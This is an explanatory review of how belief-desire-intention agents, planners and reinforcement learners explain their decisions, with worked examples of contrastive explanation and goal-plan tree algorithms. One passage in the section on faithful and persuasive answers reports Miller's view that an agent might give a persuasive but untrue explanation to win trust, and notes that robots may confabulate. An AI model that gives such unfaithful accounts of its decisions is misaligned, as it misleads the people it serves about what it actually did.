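# How belief-desire-intention agents, robots and reinforcement learners explain their decisions

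## What does it mean to explain an agent's decision?

An autonomous agent is a program or robot that chooses its own actions to reach a goal. Explainable agency is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how such an agent can give people the reasons for what it did. It is a smaller field than the explanation of machine-learning models. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, calls the first "goal-driven" and the second "data-driven". Data-driven work typically explains one output from one input, such as the label a program gave a photograph. An agent, however, acts over time, and one action may make sense only in light of another it plans to take later.

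Suppose a household robot tidies the kitchen while its owner is at work and throws away a carton of milk. The owner might later ask, "Why did you throw away the milk?", "Why didn't you ask me first?", "What would you have done if I had been at home?" or "How did you know the milk was old?" The why-questions are about a decision the robot made. The what-if question is about a situation that never arose, and the how-question is about the evidence behind the decision, perhaps a printed date that the robot's camera read.

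*What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,893 questions from 100 people who were shown short videos and written reports of household robots at work. Only 9.8% were why-questions, such as "Why did you throw away the milk immediately instead of asking me first?", and participants rated them second from last in importance among the twelve categories. Questions about simple details of the task were the most common, at 21.4%. Participants rated questions about possible trouble as the most important, such as "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?"

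That is a useful caution for a field that has worked mostly on "why" questions. But the figures may understate how often people want reasons after a robot surprises them, because the videos came from public demonstrations of robots doing household tasks and only a few of the written reports included a failure.

### Three ways to build the robot

The explanations a robot can truthfully give depend on how it chooses its actions. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) divides agents into deliberative ones, which keep a model of the world and think ahead, and reactive ones, which respond to the present situation one action at a time. Belief-desire-intention agents and planners are deliberative. The usual example of a reactive agent is one that learned its behaviour from reward without a model of the world.

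A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that uses explicit beliefs, desires and intentions to choose its actions. A belief is an entry in the program's store of information, for instance that a carton is past its expiry date. A desire is a goal, such as a tidy kitchen. An intention is a plan that the program has committed to. The programmer supplies a library of plans. *Why Bad Coffee?* (Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2022) describes each plan as having a trigger, a body of steps, and a condition that must hold before the agent can use the plan.

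The agent then runs in a cycle. It updates its beliefs from its sensors, takes up a goal, looks for plans whose conditions it believes to hold, commits to one and carries out the steps. The kitchen robot might have one plan to ask the owner about old food if the owner is at home, and another to put the food in the bin if not. It believes the owner is out, so it commits to the second plan. Developers can picture the program as a tree of goals and plans. The goal, the belief and the condition are separate items in the program, so an explanation can draw on them directly.

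A planner works out a whole course of action before the robot moves. Given a model of the environment, the current state and a goal, it returns a sequence of actions and the states expected along the way. For the goal "counter clear and rubbish outside", the sequence might be to pick up the carton, drop it in the bin, tie the bag and carry the bag to the door. The model records what each action requires, so it is easy to reconstruct why the carton goes in before the robot ties the bag. Explaining why the planner returned this sequence instead of another that would also have reached the goal can be much harder, because the search may never have generated the alternative.

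The third kind of robot learns by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. This usually starts from a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of a decision problem as states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. A transition probability, written P(s′ | s, a), is the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. A reward is a number that the designer attaches to what happens. The policy is the rule that gives the agent's action in each state. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) write the policy as P(a | s), the probability that the agent picks *a* in state *s*.

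Many learners choose by means of Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total future reward that the agent can expect if it takes the action and follows its policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first step, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

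Suppose the kitchen robot earns 5 points for a clear counter and loses 20 if it throws away milk that the owner wanted, which happens one time in ten. Phoning the owner at work loses 3 points, but the robot then always does the right thing with the carton and earns its 5. With γ set to 1, the Q-value of using the bin is 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 3 and the Q-value of phoning is −3 + 5 = 2, so the robot uses the bin. A designer who knows the rewards can see that the penalty for phoning decided the choice, because the robot would have phoned if the penalty had been 1 point instead of 3. The learner itself may have kept only the totals, 3 and 2, and it doesn't help the owner to hear that 3 is more than 2.

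### Fact and foil

"Because the milk was past its date" is true of the BDI robot, but it may not tell the owner what they wanted to know. Old milk is as much a reason to ask about the carton as to throw it away.

Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) surveys more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Its main finding is that people who ask why an event happened want to know why it happened instead of something else. The psychologist Denis Hilton, whom Miller quotes, held that one explains why a puzzling event occurred in this case and not in some contrast case. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls what happened the fact and the alternative the questioner has in mind the foil. A contrastive explanation gives only what separates the fact from the foil.

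The argument for this view is that people mostly ask about events they find abnormal or unexpected. They expected something else, and that is the foil, though they often leave it unsaid. In Miller's example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since heat would have explained that too.

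An answer can be true but useless if the person giving it mistakes the foil. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, retells the philosopher Alan Garfinkel's story of the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a journalist asked Sutton why he robbed banks, he supposedly replied that banks were where the money was. This explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything at all.

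Contrast also reduces how much has to be explained. Under Lipton's Difference Condition, explaining why P rather than Q requires citing a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. A full account of why a program labelled a picture as a crow would mention the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. An explanation of why it chose "crow" instead of "magpie" can leave out the features both birds share and mention only that magpies have white colouring.

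The philosopher Dennis Temple denied that contrastive questions are special, arguing that "Why P rather than Q?" means the same as the ordinary question "Why P and not Q?" Lipton replied that the ordinary question demands the causes of P and also the causes of Q's absence, which is more than the questioner wants. Miller supports Lipton with the example of a program that classifies insects. Someone who knows only that the insect in a picture has four wings can explain why the program called it a bee rather than a fly, since a fly has two, but could not give all the causes of the label "bee". Lipton's reply seems sound, at least for questions with a definite foil.

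Van Bouwel and Weber object on other grounds. They argue that some why-questions have no foil, spoken or unspoken, because a person may simply be curious how a fact fits into the world and want the chain of causes that led to it. Wachowiak and colleagues found an explicit alternative in 28% of the why-questions for robots. The other 72% may have had an unspoken foil or none, and the wording alone doesn't show which, so these questions don't settle the dispute.

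A question can also contrast two events that both happened, as in "Why did you throw away the milk today, but put it back in the fridge yesterday?" Miller treats this "but" question separately from the "rather than" question because the answer is a difference between two actual situations, so there is no need to imagine how the robot might have come to act otherwise.

Contrastive questions are easy to confuse with counterfactual ones, which concern what would have happened had something been different. Winikoff defines a contrastive question as one that asks why the agent did something instead of a possible alternative, and a counterfactual question as a hypothetical about something the agent did not do. For example, "Why did you throw the milk away instead of asking me?" is contrastive, while "What would you have done if I had been at home?" is counterfactual.

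Contrastive questions and judgements about causes are easy to confuse because both involve something that did not happen. Miller points out that in a contrastive question this is an outcome, such as the robot asking instead of using the bin, while in a judgement about causes it is the absence of a supposed cause. For example, we might consider whether the robot would still have used the bin if the date had not passed. Finding a good contrastive answer usually takes some of this counterfactual reasoning, so a method for one often includes techniques for the other.

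### How people explain what people do

The kitchen robot's behaviour has causes in its motors, its code, its goals and its designer's habits, and we still need a way to decide which kind an explanation should cite. The most influential guide is the psychologist Bertram Malle's theory of how people explain human behaviour. In this theory, the kind of explanation people give depends on whether the behaviour was intentional.

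Malle, Knobe and Nelson, in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (2007), illustrate the difference between reasons and mere causes with two sentences, "Anne studied all night because she wanted to do well" and "Anne was nervous about the results because she wanted to do well." Wanting to do well was Anne's reason for studying, because she chose to study in light of it. It merely caused her nervousness, which she didn't choose. People explain unintentional behaviour by mere causes, as when they say that someone yawned in a lecture for lack of sleep. If the kitchen robot had dropped the carton because its gripper was wet, the wet gripper would also be a mere cause.

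People mostly explain intentional behaviour by giving reasons. *F.EX* (Malle, 2000), a scheme for classifying explanations, sorts these reasons into beliefs, desires and valuings. Beliefs can be true or false and desires can be fulfilled, but neither applies to valuings, such as liking the music or enjoying skiing. Under the scheme, an explanation gives a reason only if one can rephrase it as the person's reason for choosing to act. Eating too many cherries explains a stomach ache but fails this test, because it isn't anyone's reason for choosing to have one.

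Explaining an action by a reason always assumes that the person was aware of the reason when deciding and that the action made sense in light of it. For example, she wanted to get fitter and believed that running would make her fitter, so she set out to run.

People sometimes explain an action by citing the background that gave rise to the agent's reasons, called the causal history of those reasons. In an example from Knobe and Malle, Jessie punishes her son. Her reason may well be that he broke a window. Her being a tyrant may also explain the punishment, but she would hardly have thought "I am a tyrant" and concluded that she should punish him. Her character is part of the causal history of her reasons, as upbringing, culture and mood can also be.

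Malle's remaining form of explanation, the enabling factor, takes the intention as given and accounts for the action's success, so it comes closer to answering "how?" than "why?" For example, the robot managed to get the carton into the bin because the lid was open.

Miller thinks this carries over to machines. He cites a 1944 experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving triangles and a circle, and the viewers described the shapes as if they had intentions, emotions and personalities. In *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025), participants judged explanations in terms of purpose to be significantly better than counterfactual ones, regardless of whether a person or a computer was driving. These ratings don't show whether the explanations helped people understand the vehicle better.

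BDI agents are the obvious agents to apply the theory to because they already contain beliefs and goals. Winikoff and colleagues add valuings, expressed as preferences between available options, such as good coffee over bad.

Malle's distinction between reasons and causal history is harder to apply to programs than it looks. Miller considers a planning agent that chose one action over another because it cost less. He classes this preference as causal history because keeping costs down is like a personality trait of the agent. Winikoff and colleagues would count it as a valuing, and so as a reason. Malle's own test depends on what the person had in mind, and a program has no clear equivalent. One workable substitute is to treat the preference as a reason if the program compared the costs when it chose, and as causal history if the designer compared them beforehand and coded only the winning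 action.

### A small causal model

To answer "why?" and "what if?", a machine needs causes in a form it can calculate with. The usual tool is the structural causal model, which consists of variables and equations. Miller takes his version from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model, while each endogenous variable has an equation that determines its value from other variables.

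The BDI version of the kitchen robot needs three endogenous variables. *D* records whether the date on the carton has passed, *H* whether the owner is at home, and *A* what the robot does. Outside circumstances set *D* and *H*. The equation for *A* is:

- *A* = fridge, if *D* = no
- *A* = ask, if *D* = yes and *H* = yes
- *A* = bin, if *D* = yes and *H* = no

On the day in question, *D* was yes and *H* was no, so the carton went into the bin. To find out what a change would have done, we can use an intervention, which means overriding a variable with a new value, leaving the other equations alone and recalculating. Setting *H* to yes changes *A* to "ask", which answers the owner's what-if question.

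The same three lines are enough to answer the contrastive questions. The agent chose the bin instead of asking because the owner was out (*H*). The date had passed in both cases, so it does not explain the difference. The agent chose the bin instead of the fridge because the date had passed (*D*). The owner's whereabouts do not matter here, because milk within its date goes back in the fridge whoever is at home. Miller defines a contrastive cause as a pair made up of the value that held and the value that the foil would have needed. Here the pairs are (*H* = no, *H* = yes) for asking and (*D* = yes, *D* = no) for the fridge.

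In this example the equations follow from the plan library, because a programmer wrote down the conditions. Nobody wrote down the conditions for the robot that learned from reward, so someone has to draw up the model or find a way to extract it from behaviour.

### Faithful and persuasive answers

The owner might also hear that old milk can make people ill. This is true and reassuring, and it defends the decision well. But it doesn't explain how the robot decided if the robot learned from the rewards described earlier, because nothing in them represents illness and the penalty for a phone call made the difference. Miller calls an account of why a decision is good a justification, which need not describe how the decision came about. A faithful explanation reports what actually produced the decision.

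Miller does not treat unfaithful explanations as always wrong. He writes that if the purpose is to win someone's trust, persuasion could in some cases matter more than giving the true cause, and that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better if it leads the person to act in some positive way. He grants that the explainer and the listener then want different things. The listener can be worse off as a result. In the kitchen example, telling the robot that calls are welcome would have saved the carton. An owner who hears about the phone call can make that change, but one who hears about illness may start buying fresher milk instead.

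An explanation can be unfaithful without any intent to mislead. Many methods are post-hoc, meaning that they produce an explanation after the decision, and Sado and colleagues note that this explanation need not follow the reasoning that led to the decision. Language models add to the risk because they easily produce fluent reasons. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a robot's question-answering module without access to proper records may confabulate, giving answers that are statistically likely but unrelated to what the robot did.

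A completely faithful explanation can also be hard to follow. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues observe that the most reliable explanation of a complex model would be a detailed breakdown of its code, while the easiest to follow might be a simplified and possibly misleading description. Miller recommends that an agent have a separate, simpler model of its decision-making to use in explanations, and accepts that this model may only approximate the original.

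We can still test an approximate explanation. "I threw it away because you were out" implies that the robot would have asked if the owner had been at home. The owner can check this by leaving an old carton on the counter, staying in the next room, and seeing whether the robot asks before throwing it away.

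## How does a belief-desire-intention agent explain what it did?

A BDI agent often does not need the separate, simplified model that Miller recommends, because the program that chooses its actions already contains the reasons for them. If that program also logs its actions and the conditions at each step, a second program can look up the answer to "Why did you do that?" instead of inferring it from the agent's behaviour.

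Earlier systems for explaining the characters in training simulations had no access to the characters' actual beliefs. *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, by Harbers, Broekens and colleagues, describes one called Debrief, which inferred what a character must have believed. Another reported only physical facts, such as a character's location and health.

An agent that has access to its reasons may still give an unclear answer. In *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*, Dennis and Oren (2022) warn that low-level plans are often too detailed for people to follow, and that understanding them may take about as much effort as debugging any other program. The kitchen robot's library might contain dozens of plans for moving its arm. An owner who asks about the milk doesn't want to hear about those, so any method of explanation has to select what to include.

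### One goal or one belief

The early methods used fixed patterns to select what to include in an explanation. Harbers and colleagues worked on virtual training, in which a trainee firefighter, for example, works alongside simulated team members and needs to understand afterwards why they acted as they did. The researchers built each character as a hierarchy of goals with actions at the bottom. Beliefs attached to the goals and actions determined when the character could adopt a goal or perform an action.

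The hierarchy offers a few possible explanations for an action. If the kitchen robot picks up the carton, it could cite the goal directly above the action (to throw the carton away), the goal above that (to tidy the kitchen), the belief that enabled the action (that the date had passed), or the next step (to drop the carton in the bin).

Harbers and colleagues report three studies of which explanation pattern people find useful. In the first, eight instructors from the Royal Netherlands Navy played a 20-minute scenario about a fire aboard a ship. They then explained 12 of the characters' actions in their own words, as they would to trainees. Their 88 explanations contained 52 beliefs and 62 goals, and none had more than two elements. When the instructors chose from ready-made explanations, they mostly chose goals. For actions in a fixed sequence, they chose the goal directly above the action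 51% of the time. For actions that the character could do in any order, they chose the goal one level above that 50% of the time.

The second study asked 20 people who did not know the task to choose explanations for 16 actions of a leading firefighter. They tended to choose beliefs. They chose the enabling belief 85% of the time when the character had picked one option out of several, and 97% of the time when an action applied only under certain conditions.

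The third study used a familiar task, making pancakes. Thirty people who could make them explained 11 actions of a simulated cook, and then three groups of ten each rated one pattern of explanation for usefulness on a scale from 1 to 5. Explanations that cited the goal above the action scored between 2.9 and 3.2, depending on the type of action, and those that cited the enabling belief scored between 2.4 and 2.8. Explanations that cited the next step scored 3.4 for actions that the cook could do in any order, but only 2.0 for choices and 1.8 for fixed sequences.

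Harbers and colleagues suggest that newcomers wanted explanations that cite beliefs because beliefs are harder to infer than goals. A newcomer can guess that a firefighter wants to put out the fire, but not what the firefighter has just heard over the radio. This is plausible, but the three studies were small and also differed in their tasks and in how people gave their answers.

After the ratings, participants in the pancake study saw the cook's whole hierarchy and marked the parts they would use themselves, 1.7 on average. In *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, Broekens, Harbers and colleagues concluded that every action seemed to need at least one element besides the goal above it. None of the patterns included preferences, so they could not explain why an agent chose one available option over another.

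### The goal-plan tree

In 2021 Winikoff and colleagues replaced the fixed patterns with a general algorithm. It works on a goal-plan tree, which shows how a BDI agent's goals break down into subgoals, alternatives and actions. Winikoff later defined the tree as follows:

- A tree is either an action, with a name, a precondition and a postcondition, or a goal, with a name, a type and one or more children.
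- A child is a condition together with a tree.

The precondition of an action must hold before the agent can perform it, and the postcondition holds afterwards. The type of a goal determines what the agent does with its children:

- *all*: it does every child, in any order.
- *seq*: it does every child, in the order given.
- *one*: it chooses one child whose condition holds.
- *sone*: it goes through the children in order and takes the first whose condition holds.
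- *xone*: it chooses one child, and the conditions are such that only one can ever hold.

The types *all* and *seq* are AND nodes, and the other three are OR nodes. The *xone* label is there to aid explanation, by showing that the chosen option's condition already rules out the other options.

The standard example is about coffee. Jo, an academic visiting another university, can get free but bad coffee from a kitchen machine that needs a staff card, good coffee from the pod machine in Ann's office, or very good but expensive coffee from a shop a few buildings away. For an agent with the same options, the tree is:

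- `getCoffee` (*one*)
  - `getKitchenCoffee` (*seq*), if a staff card is available
    - `getStaffCard` (*one*): `getOwnCard` if the agent has its own card, or `getOthersCard` if a colleague is available
    - `goto(kitchen)`
    - `getCoffee(kitchen)`
  - `getOfficeCoffee` (*seq*), if Ann is in her office
    - `goto(office)`, then `getPod`, then `getCoffee(office)`
  - `getShopCoffee` (*seq*), if the agent has money
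    - `goto(shop)`, then `pay(shop)`, then `getCoffee(shop)`

### From the tree to an answer

The algorithm takes the tree, the trace (the sequence of actions the agent performed) and a question of the form "Why did you do X?" If X is not in the trace, the algorithm answers that the agent didn't do it. Otherwise it collects explanatory factors, each of which is a single desire, belief or valuing.

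It finds the desires by walking up the tree from X and collecting every goal except the OR nodes. It skips OR nodes because the options below them are more informative. For example, someone who hears that the agent wanted kitchen coffee does not also need to hear that it wanted coffee.

Beliefs enter the answer in three ways:

1. The algorithm includes the preconditions of X and of every action before X in the trace, since without them the agent would never have got as far as X. It leaves out any precondition that an earlier step of the plan was bound to bring about. For example, the agent must be at the shop to get coffee there, but it made that true itself by walking to the shop.
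2. It includes the condition on X and the conditions on all the nodes above X, because these made the route down to X available.
3. It includes conditions that failed and so ruled out other options. At a *one* node, this covers every other option whose condition was false. At a *sone* node, it covers only the options earlier in the order, because the agent never reached the later ones. An *xone* node adds nothing, because the condition that held already implies that the others did not.

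Valuings come from the *one* nodes above X. At each of these nodes where the agent passed over another available option, the algorithm adds that the agent preferred the option it took. The types *sone* and *xone* leave the agent only one option, so they produce no valuings.

In Winikoff's worked example, the agent fetched its own staff card, went to the kitchen and got coffee. A colleague's card was also available and the agent had money, but Ann was not in her office. The answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six factors. In the table, D, B and V stand for desire, belief and valuing, ¬ means "not", and the agent prefers the option to the right of the < sign.

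| Factor | In words | Rule that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| D: `getKitchenCoffee` | It wanted kitchen coffee. | A goal above the action that is not an OR node |
| B: `ownCard` | It had its own card. | The precondition of the action, and also the condition on its node |
| B: `staffCardAvailable` | A staff card was available. | The condition on a node above the action |
| B: ¬`AnnInOffice` | Ann was not in her office. | A failed condition that ruled out another option |
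| V: `getOthersCard` < `getOwnCard` | It preferred its own card to a colleague's. | An available option passed over at `getStaffCard` |
| V: `getShopCoffee` < `getKitchenCoffee` | It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. | An available option passed over at `getCoffee` |

The explanation omits the goals `getStaffCard` and `getCoffee` because both are OR nodes. If Ann had been in her office, the explanation would have replaced the belief about her with a third valuing, a preference for kitchen coffee over office coffee. It therefore describes an option the agent did not take as either impossible or less attractive.

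All six factors are relevant to the action, but only two concern the choice of card. The other four explain why the agent was getting kitchen coffee at all. A person who already knew that would have to pick out the two that matter, unless they asked a contrastive question, which would limit the explanation to those two.

The 2021 algorithm can also produce two more kinds of factor. One is a link, which explains an action by a later action that it makes possible. For example, the agent goes to the kitchen because it has to be there to get the coffee. The algorithm adds a link if the later action needs the result of the earlier one and can only happen after it.

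The other addition deals with failure. Suppose the agent sets out for Ann's office, but she leaves for a meeting before it arrives. The office plan fails, so the agent returns to the nearest OR node above and tries another option, the shop. The algorithm ignores the failed steps when it collects the other factors, and it adds a factor that reports the failure. If asked why it went to the shop, the agent can answer that it had money, prefers good coffee to bad, and had tried and failed to get pod coffee.

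A final step turns the factors into English. For the question "Why did you pay at the shop?", it produces a sentence with a belief (the agent had money), a valuing (the shop has the best coffee, and quality matters most), a link (the agent needed to pay to get the coffee) and a desire (the agent wanted shop coffee).

### Where the preferences come from

The algorithm inferred both valuings in the six-factor answer from what the agent did. Shop coffee was available and the agent went to the kitchen, so the algorithm concluded that the agent preferred the kitchen. This explanation is faithful only if a preference determined the choice. Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues note in *No Pizza for You* that programmers sometimes settle such choices by the order in which they list the plans in a file. An agent that took the first available plan would give the same answer, even though nothing in its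 program had compared the two options.

The remedy is to store preferences that the agent uses to choose. Winikoff and colleagues label each way of getting coffee with its quality, cost and distance, and record which of these matters most. The explanation can then include the reason for a preference, such as that the agent accepted worse coffee from the kitchen because the kitchen was cheaper and closer than the shop. Jo ranks real coffee above everything else, so an agent that followed Jo's priorities would have gone to the shop. The agent in the six-factor example must have had different priorities, but the valuing alone does not show what they were.

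Cranefield and colleagues go further and derive preferences from general values such as health, wealth and sustainability. Their example is a robot that chooses meals for an elderly person. The programmer labels each plan with its effect on the values. Serving pizza adds 20 to the score for following the user's wishes, but eating it subtracts 5 from the health score, while eating a frozen meal adds 10.

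Each value *v* has a target T(*v*) and a current level S(*v*), which falls over time if the robot does nothing for that value. When the robot pursues a goal *g*, the current importance of the value is:

CI(v) = sal(v, g) × f(T(v) − S(v))

Here sal(*v*, *g*) is how relevant the value is to the goal, and *f* turns the shortfall from the target into a degree of urgency. The robot then looks for the course of action with the best weighted total across all the values.

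Such a preference can change from day to day. A robot that preferred pizza on Monday may choose the frozen meal after a week of pizza, because health has fallen so far below its target. "I preferred the frozen meal" would be a faithful answer, but the user would learn more if the robot said it was making up for the pizza. Cranefield and colleagues expect values to make agents easier to explain, because a few stable values can account for many unrelated decisions.

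### Which reasons people prefer

Two surveys tested whether people want explanations to include preferences. In the first, Winikoff and colleagues showed 109 people the coffee scenario and asked them to rank five explanations of the agent's behavior. One explanation followed a pattern from Harbers's work and gave the goal and the enabling belief, for example that the agent wanted coffee and believed Ann was in her room. People ranked it below an explanation that combined beliefs with valuings and below one that made a specific comparison between the coffees. The vague valuing that this was the best coffee available came last, except among people who had seen the agent go to the shop, who considered it quite a good explanation.

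In the second survey, reported in Winikoff and Sidorenko's *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (2023), 74 participants imagined a phone assistant called SAM that buys a bus ticket for someone who usually walks or cycles home. The surprised user presses a "please explain" button. The full explanation contained two beliefs (no bicycle was available, and there was money for the bus), a valuing (the bus was quickest, and SAM believed speed mattered most to the user), a link (the user needed a ticket to take the bus) and a desire (SAM wanted to let the user take the bus).

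Participants ranked five versions of this explanation. They liked the version with beliefs and valuings best, followed by the full version and the version with only valuings, which did not differ significantly. The two versions without valuings came last. Winikoff and Sidorenko then estimated how each kind of element changed the odds that people would prefer an explanation. A valuing multiplied the odds by about 11, a belief by 2.3 and a desire by 1.7, while a link cut them by about two thirds.

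Winikoff and Sidorenko conclude that explanations should include valuings, and that the single-element explanations of earlier work are too short. But the version with only valuings did as well as the full one and better than the one with beliefs and desires, so the content of an explanation seems to matter more than the number of elements in it. The result for links is uncertain because only the longest version contained one, and people may have disliked its length rather than the link. The two researchers recommend more tests before anyone leaves links out.

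The scenarios may have favoured valuings. Jo and the user of SAM each had several options, and the natural question was why the agent chose this one, which a preference obviously answers. A preference would not explain much if a robot were asked why it opened a cupboard and that cupboard was the only place where it could find a cup.

Both surveys measured what people liked, and participants in the second also rated how well they understood each explanation. Neither survey tested whether participants could predict what the agent would do next. Winikoff and Sidorenko found only a moderate correlation (0.46) between trust in SAM and trust in technology in general, which leaves room for explanations to affect trust in SAM.

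### Finding the disagreement through dialogue

The methods described so far give the whole answer at once, whatever the questioner already knows. Dennis and Oren propose a dialogue to find where the person and the agent disagree. Each has a trace, meaning a step-by-step record of percepts (what the sensors reported), beliefs, chosen plans and actions. The agent's trace is its log, and the person's is what they think happened or should have happened. If both run the program by the same rules, their traces can differ only because they have different plans or priorities, started from different beliefs, or received different percepts.

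The dialogue starts with "Why did you do A at time T?" or "Why didn't you?" and works backwards:

- The answer to why an action happened is the plan that triggered it. The other side can accept this, reply that it knows of no such plan, argue that another plan had priority, or ask why the agent selected the plan.
- The answer to why the agent selected a plan is the set of beliefs that the plan required, with the times at which each of them held. The other side can accept or dispute each belief.
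- The answer to why a belief held is either a percept, which ends that line of questioning, or an earlier plan that added the belief.

Dennis and Oren prove that the dialogue must end, because each round of questions moves to an earlier time. They also prove that if the two sides disagree about an action, some dialogue will lead to the root of the disagreement.

In one example, a rover has to drive to a waypoint and then to a drilling site, but it stops at the waypoint. The person asks why it did not drive on to the site at step 17, and the rover asks why it should have. The person names the plan they expected and the three beliefs it required: that the rover was at the waypoint, that it had the goal of reaching the site, and that the terrain was safe. The rover agrees with the first two, but its log records the terrain as unsafe from step 15. When the person asks why, the rover answers that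 it perceived this. After 12 dialogue moves, the person knows which of their assumptions was wrong.

This precision requires a lot of work from the user. In the rover dialogue, the person has to name a plan, list its conditions and state when each belief began to hold. An engineer with the program at hand could do this, but the owner of the milk could not. No person took part in the published examples. Two programs generated them, and Dennis and Oren labelled one "human" for convenience.

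Dennis and Oren also chose these examples from many because they made intuitive sense. Many of the others contained digressions that would look redundant to a person. The worst-case length of a dialogue is proportional to the number of plans multiplied by the number of time steps and the number of beliefs that a plan requires. For the rover, with 4 plans, 17 steps and up to 3 beliefs per plan, the product is 204. They reduce the digressions by having each side ask "why?" only about points where its own trace differs.

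A dialogue may uncover only one disagreement, so a person with several false assumptions has to correct one and start again. The method also assumes that both sides apply the rules of the program perfectly and forget nothing. Dennis and Oren leave it to future work to drop this assumption and to test the dialogue on users.

Another of their examples shows the advantage of comparing traces. A robot at a storage site inspects the barrels when the person expected it to inspect the walls. The person believes the walls have priority, but the robot's program ranks the two tasks equally, and the robot picks at random between equal plans. An algorithm that infers a valuing from every choice would have reported that the robot preferred the barrels. The dialogue instead reveals the person's mistaken belief about priorities, but only to the robot, and telling the person would take a further message.

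### Explaining where an intention came from

If an explanation cites a desire, someone may ask why the agent had that desire. A goal-plan tree can be used to explain a desire only by citing a higher goal, and the goal at the top of the tree has none above it. The reason may lie outside the agent, for instance in a request from someone else.

Khan (2022), in *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States*, looks for the cause of an agent's intention. He uses the situation calculus, a logic that represents each situation as the result of a sequence of actions. Given a history of actions and an effect to explain, the analysis finds which of those actions caused it. Earlier work in this logic could find the causes of what an agent knows. Khan extends it to goals and intentions, so a request can count as a cause.

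In his example, a rescue drone intends to reach its destination by way of a particular location. A controller knows that there is a thunderstorm there, but the drone does not. If the controller asks the drone to go another way, the drone takes on a new goal and changes its route. Its intention explains the detour, the request explains the intention, and the controller's knowledge of the storm explains the request. A puzzled observer probably wants to hear about the controller's knowledge of the storm, but that is not among the drone's own reasons. In Malle's terms, the request and the storm belong to the causal history of the drone's reasons.

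The kitchen robot might likewise have thrown away the milk because the owner's partner asked it that morning to clear out old food. To explain this, it would need to log requests as well as its own actions. Khan keeps his example simple by having the drones always adopt the controller's requests, so the request is enough to explain the intention. A robot that could refuse requests would also have to explain why it agreed.

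## How can a belief-desire-intention agent answer "why this instead of that"?

Winikoff extends the 2021 algorithm to answer questions of the form "Why did you do X instead of F?", where F is called the foil. The extended algorithm still explains why the agent did X, but it leaves out the factors that have no bearing on why the agent didn't do F. For example, if the coffee agent is asked "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?", the answer includes only two of the six factors in its full explanation.

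Jasinski, Morveli-Espinoza and Tacla (2023), in *Towards Generating P-Contrastive Explanations for Goal Selection in Extended-BDI Agents*, had already used contrastive explanations for how a BDI agent selects its goals. Winikoff knew of no earlier method that did the same for actions.

### The foil as a filter

In a goal-plan tree, the paths from the top to actions X and F are the same until they split at the closest common ancestor, the lowest node above both actions. The agent's reasons for reaching that node apply equally to X and F, so they can't explain why it did X instead of F.

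The filter changes the earlier rules as follows:

- The algorithm keeps a goal above X only if that goal is not also above F. As before, it leaves out OR nodes.
- It keeps the preconditions of X but drops those of earlier actions.
- It keeps the condition on X, and the condition on each node above X that is not also above F.
- It keeps failed conditions and valuings only from choices that the agent made at the closest common ancestor, or lower down on the way to X.

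In the formal definition, the test "N is an ancestor of X" becomes a stricter one:

ancest_F(N, X) = ancest(N, X) and not ancest(N, F)

The last rule makes an exception for the closest common ancestor. That node is above both actions, so it fails the stricter test, but it is where the agent chose between the two branches.

The algorithm drops earlier preconditions based on the philosopher Paul Grice's view that conversation is cooperative and people try to say what is relevant. On this view, a person who asks about X implies that X was the first thing they didn't expect, so the algorithm can treat everything the agent did before X as accepted.

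At a *sone* node, where the agent takes the first available option in a fixed order, the filter also drops any option that comes before the foil. Suppose an agent always tries the office, then the kitchen, then the shop, and ends up at the shop. If someone asks why it didn't go to the kitchen, it answers that no staff card was available. The answer leaves out Ann's absence, which explains why the agent moved on from the office, because the agent would have had to move on from the office to reach the kitchen too.

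For the question about the two cards, the closest common ancestor is `getStaffCard`, and the answer shrinks from six factors to two:

| Factor | Kept? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It had its own card. | Yes | This is a precondition of the action itself. |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's. | Yes | The agent made this choice at `getStaffCard`, where the routes part. |
| It wanted kitchen coffee. | No | This goal is above both ways of getting a card. |
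| A staff card was available. | No | This condition is on `getKitchenCoffee`, which is above both cards. |
| Ann was not in her office. | No | This ruled out an option at `getCoffee`, higher up the tree. |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. | No | The agent made this choice at `getCoffee` too. |

The filter removes fewer factors when the two options split higher up the tree. Suppose the person asks why the agent got its own card instead of going to the shop. These routes split at `getCoffee`, the top of the tree, so they share nothing that the filter could remove. The rules return all six factors, including the preference for the agent's own card over a colleague's and the fact that Ann was out, though neither distinguishes the kitchen from the shop. They are included because the rule for *one* nodes keeps a factor for every option the agent passed over, whether or not the foil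 belongs to that option. Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, in *AgentSpeaX* (2026), describe a stricter filter that keeps only the beliefs and valuings about alternatives relevant to the foil.

### Valid foils and unstated ones

A valid foil F is an action that the agent could have done instead of X. To check this directly, a program would have to search possible traces for one in which F replaces X. Winikoff uses a simpler test on the tree. The closest common ancestor of X and F must be an OR node, and each action must be a possible first step of its own branch below that node.

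The valid foils for getting the agent's own card are getting a colleague's card, walking to Ann's office and walking to the shop. Paying at the shop is not a valid foil because the agent would have to walk there first.

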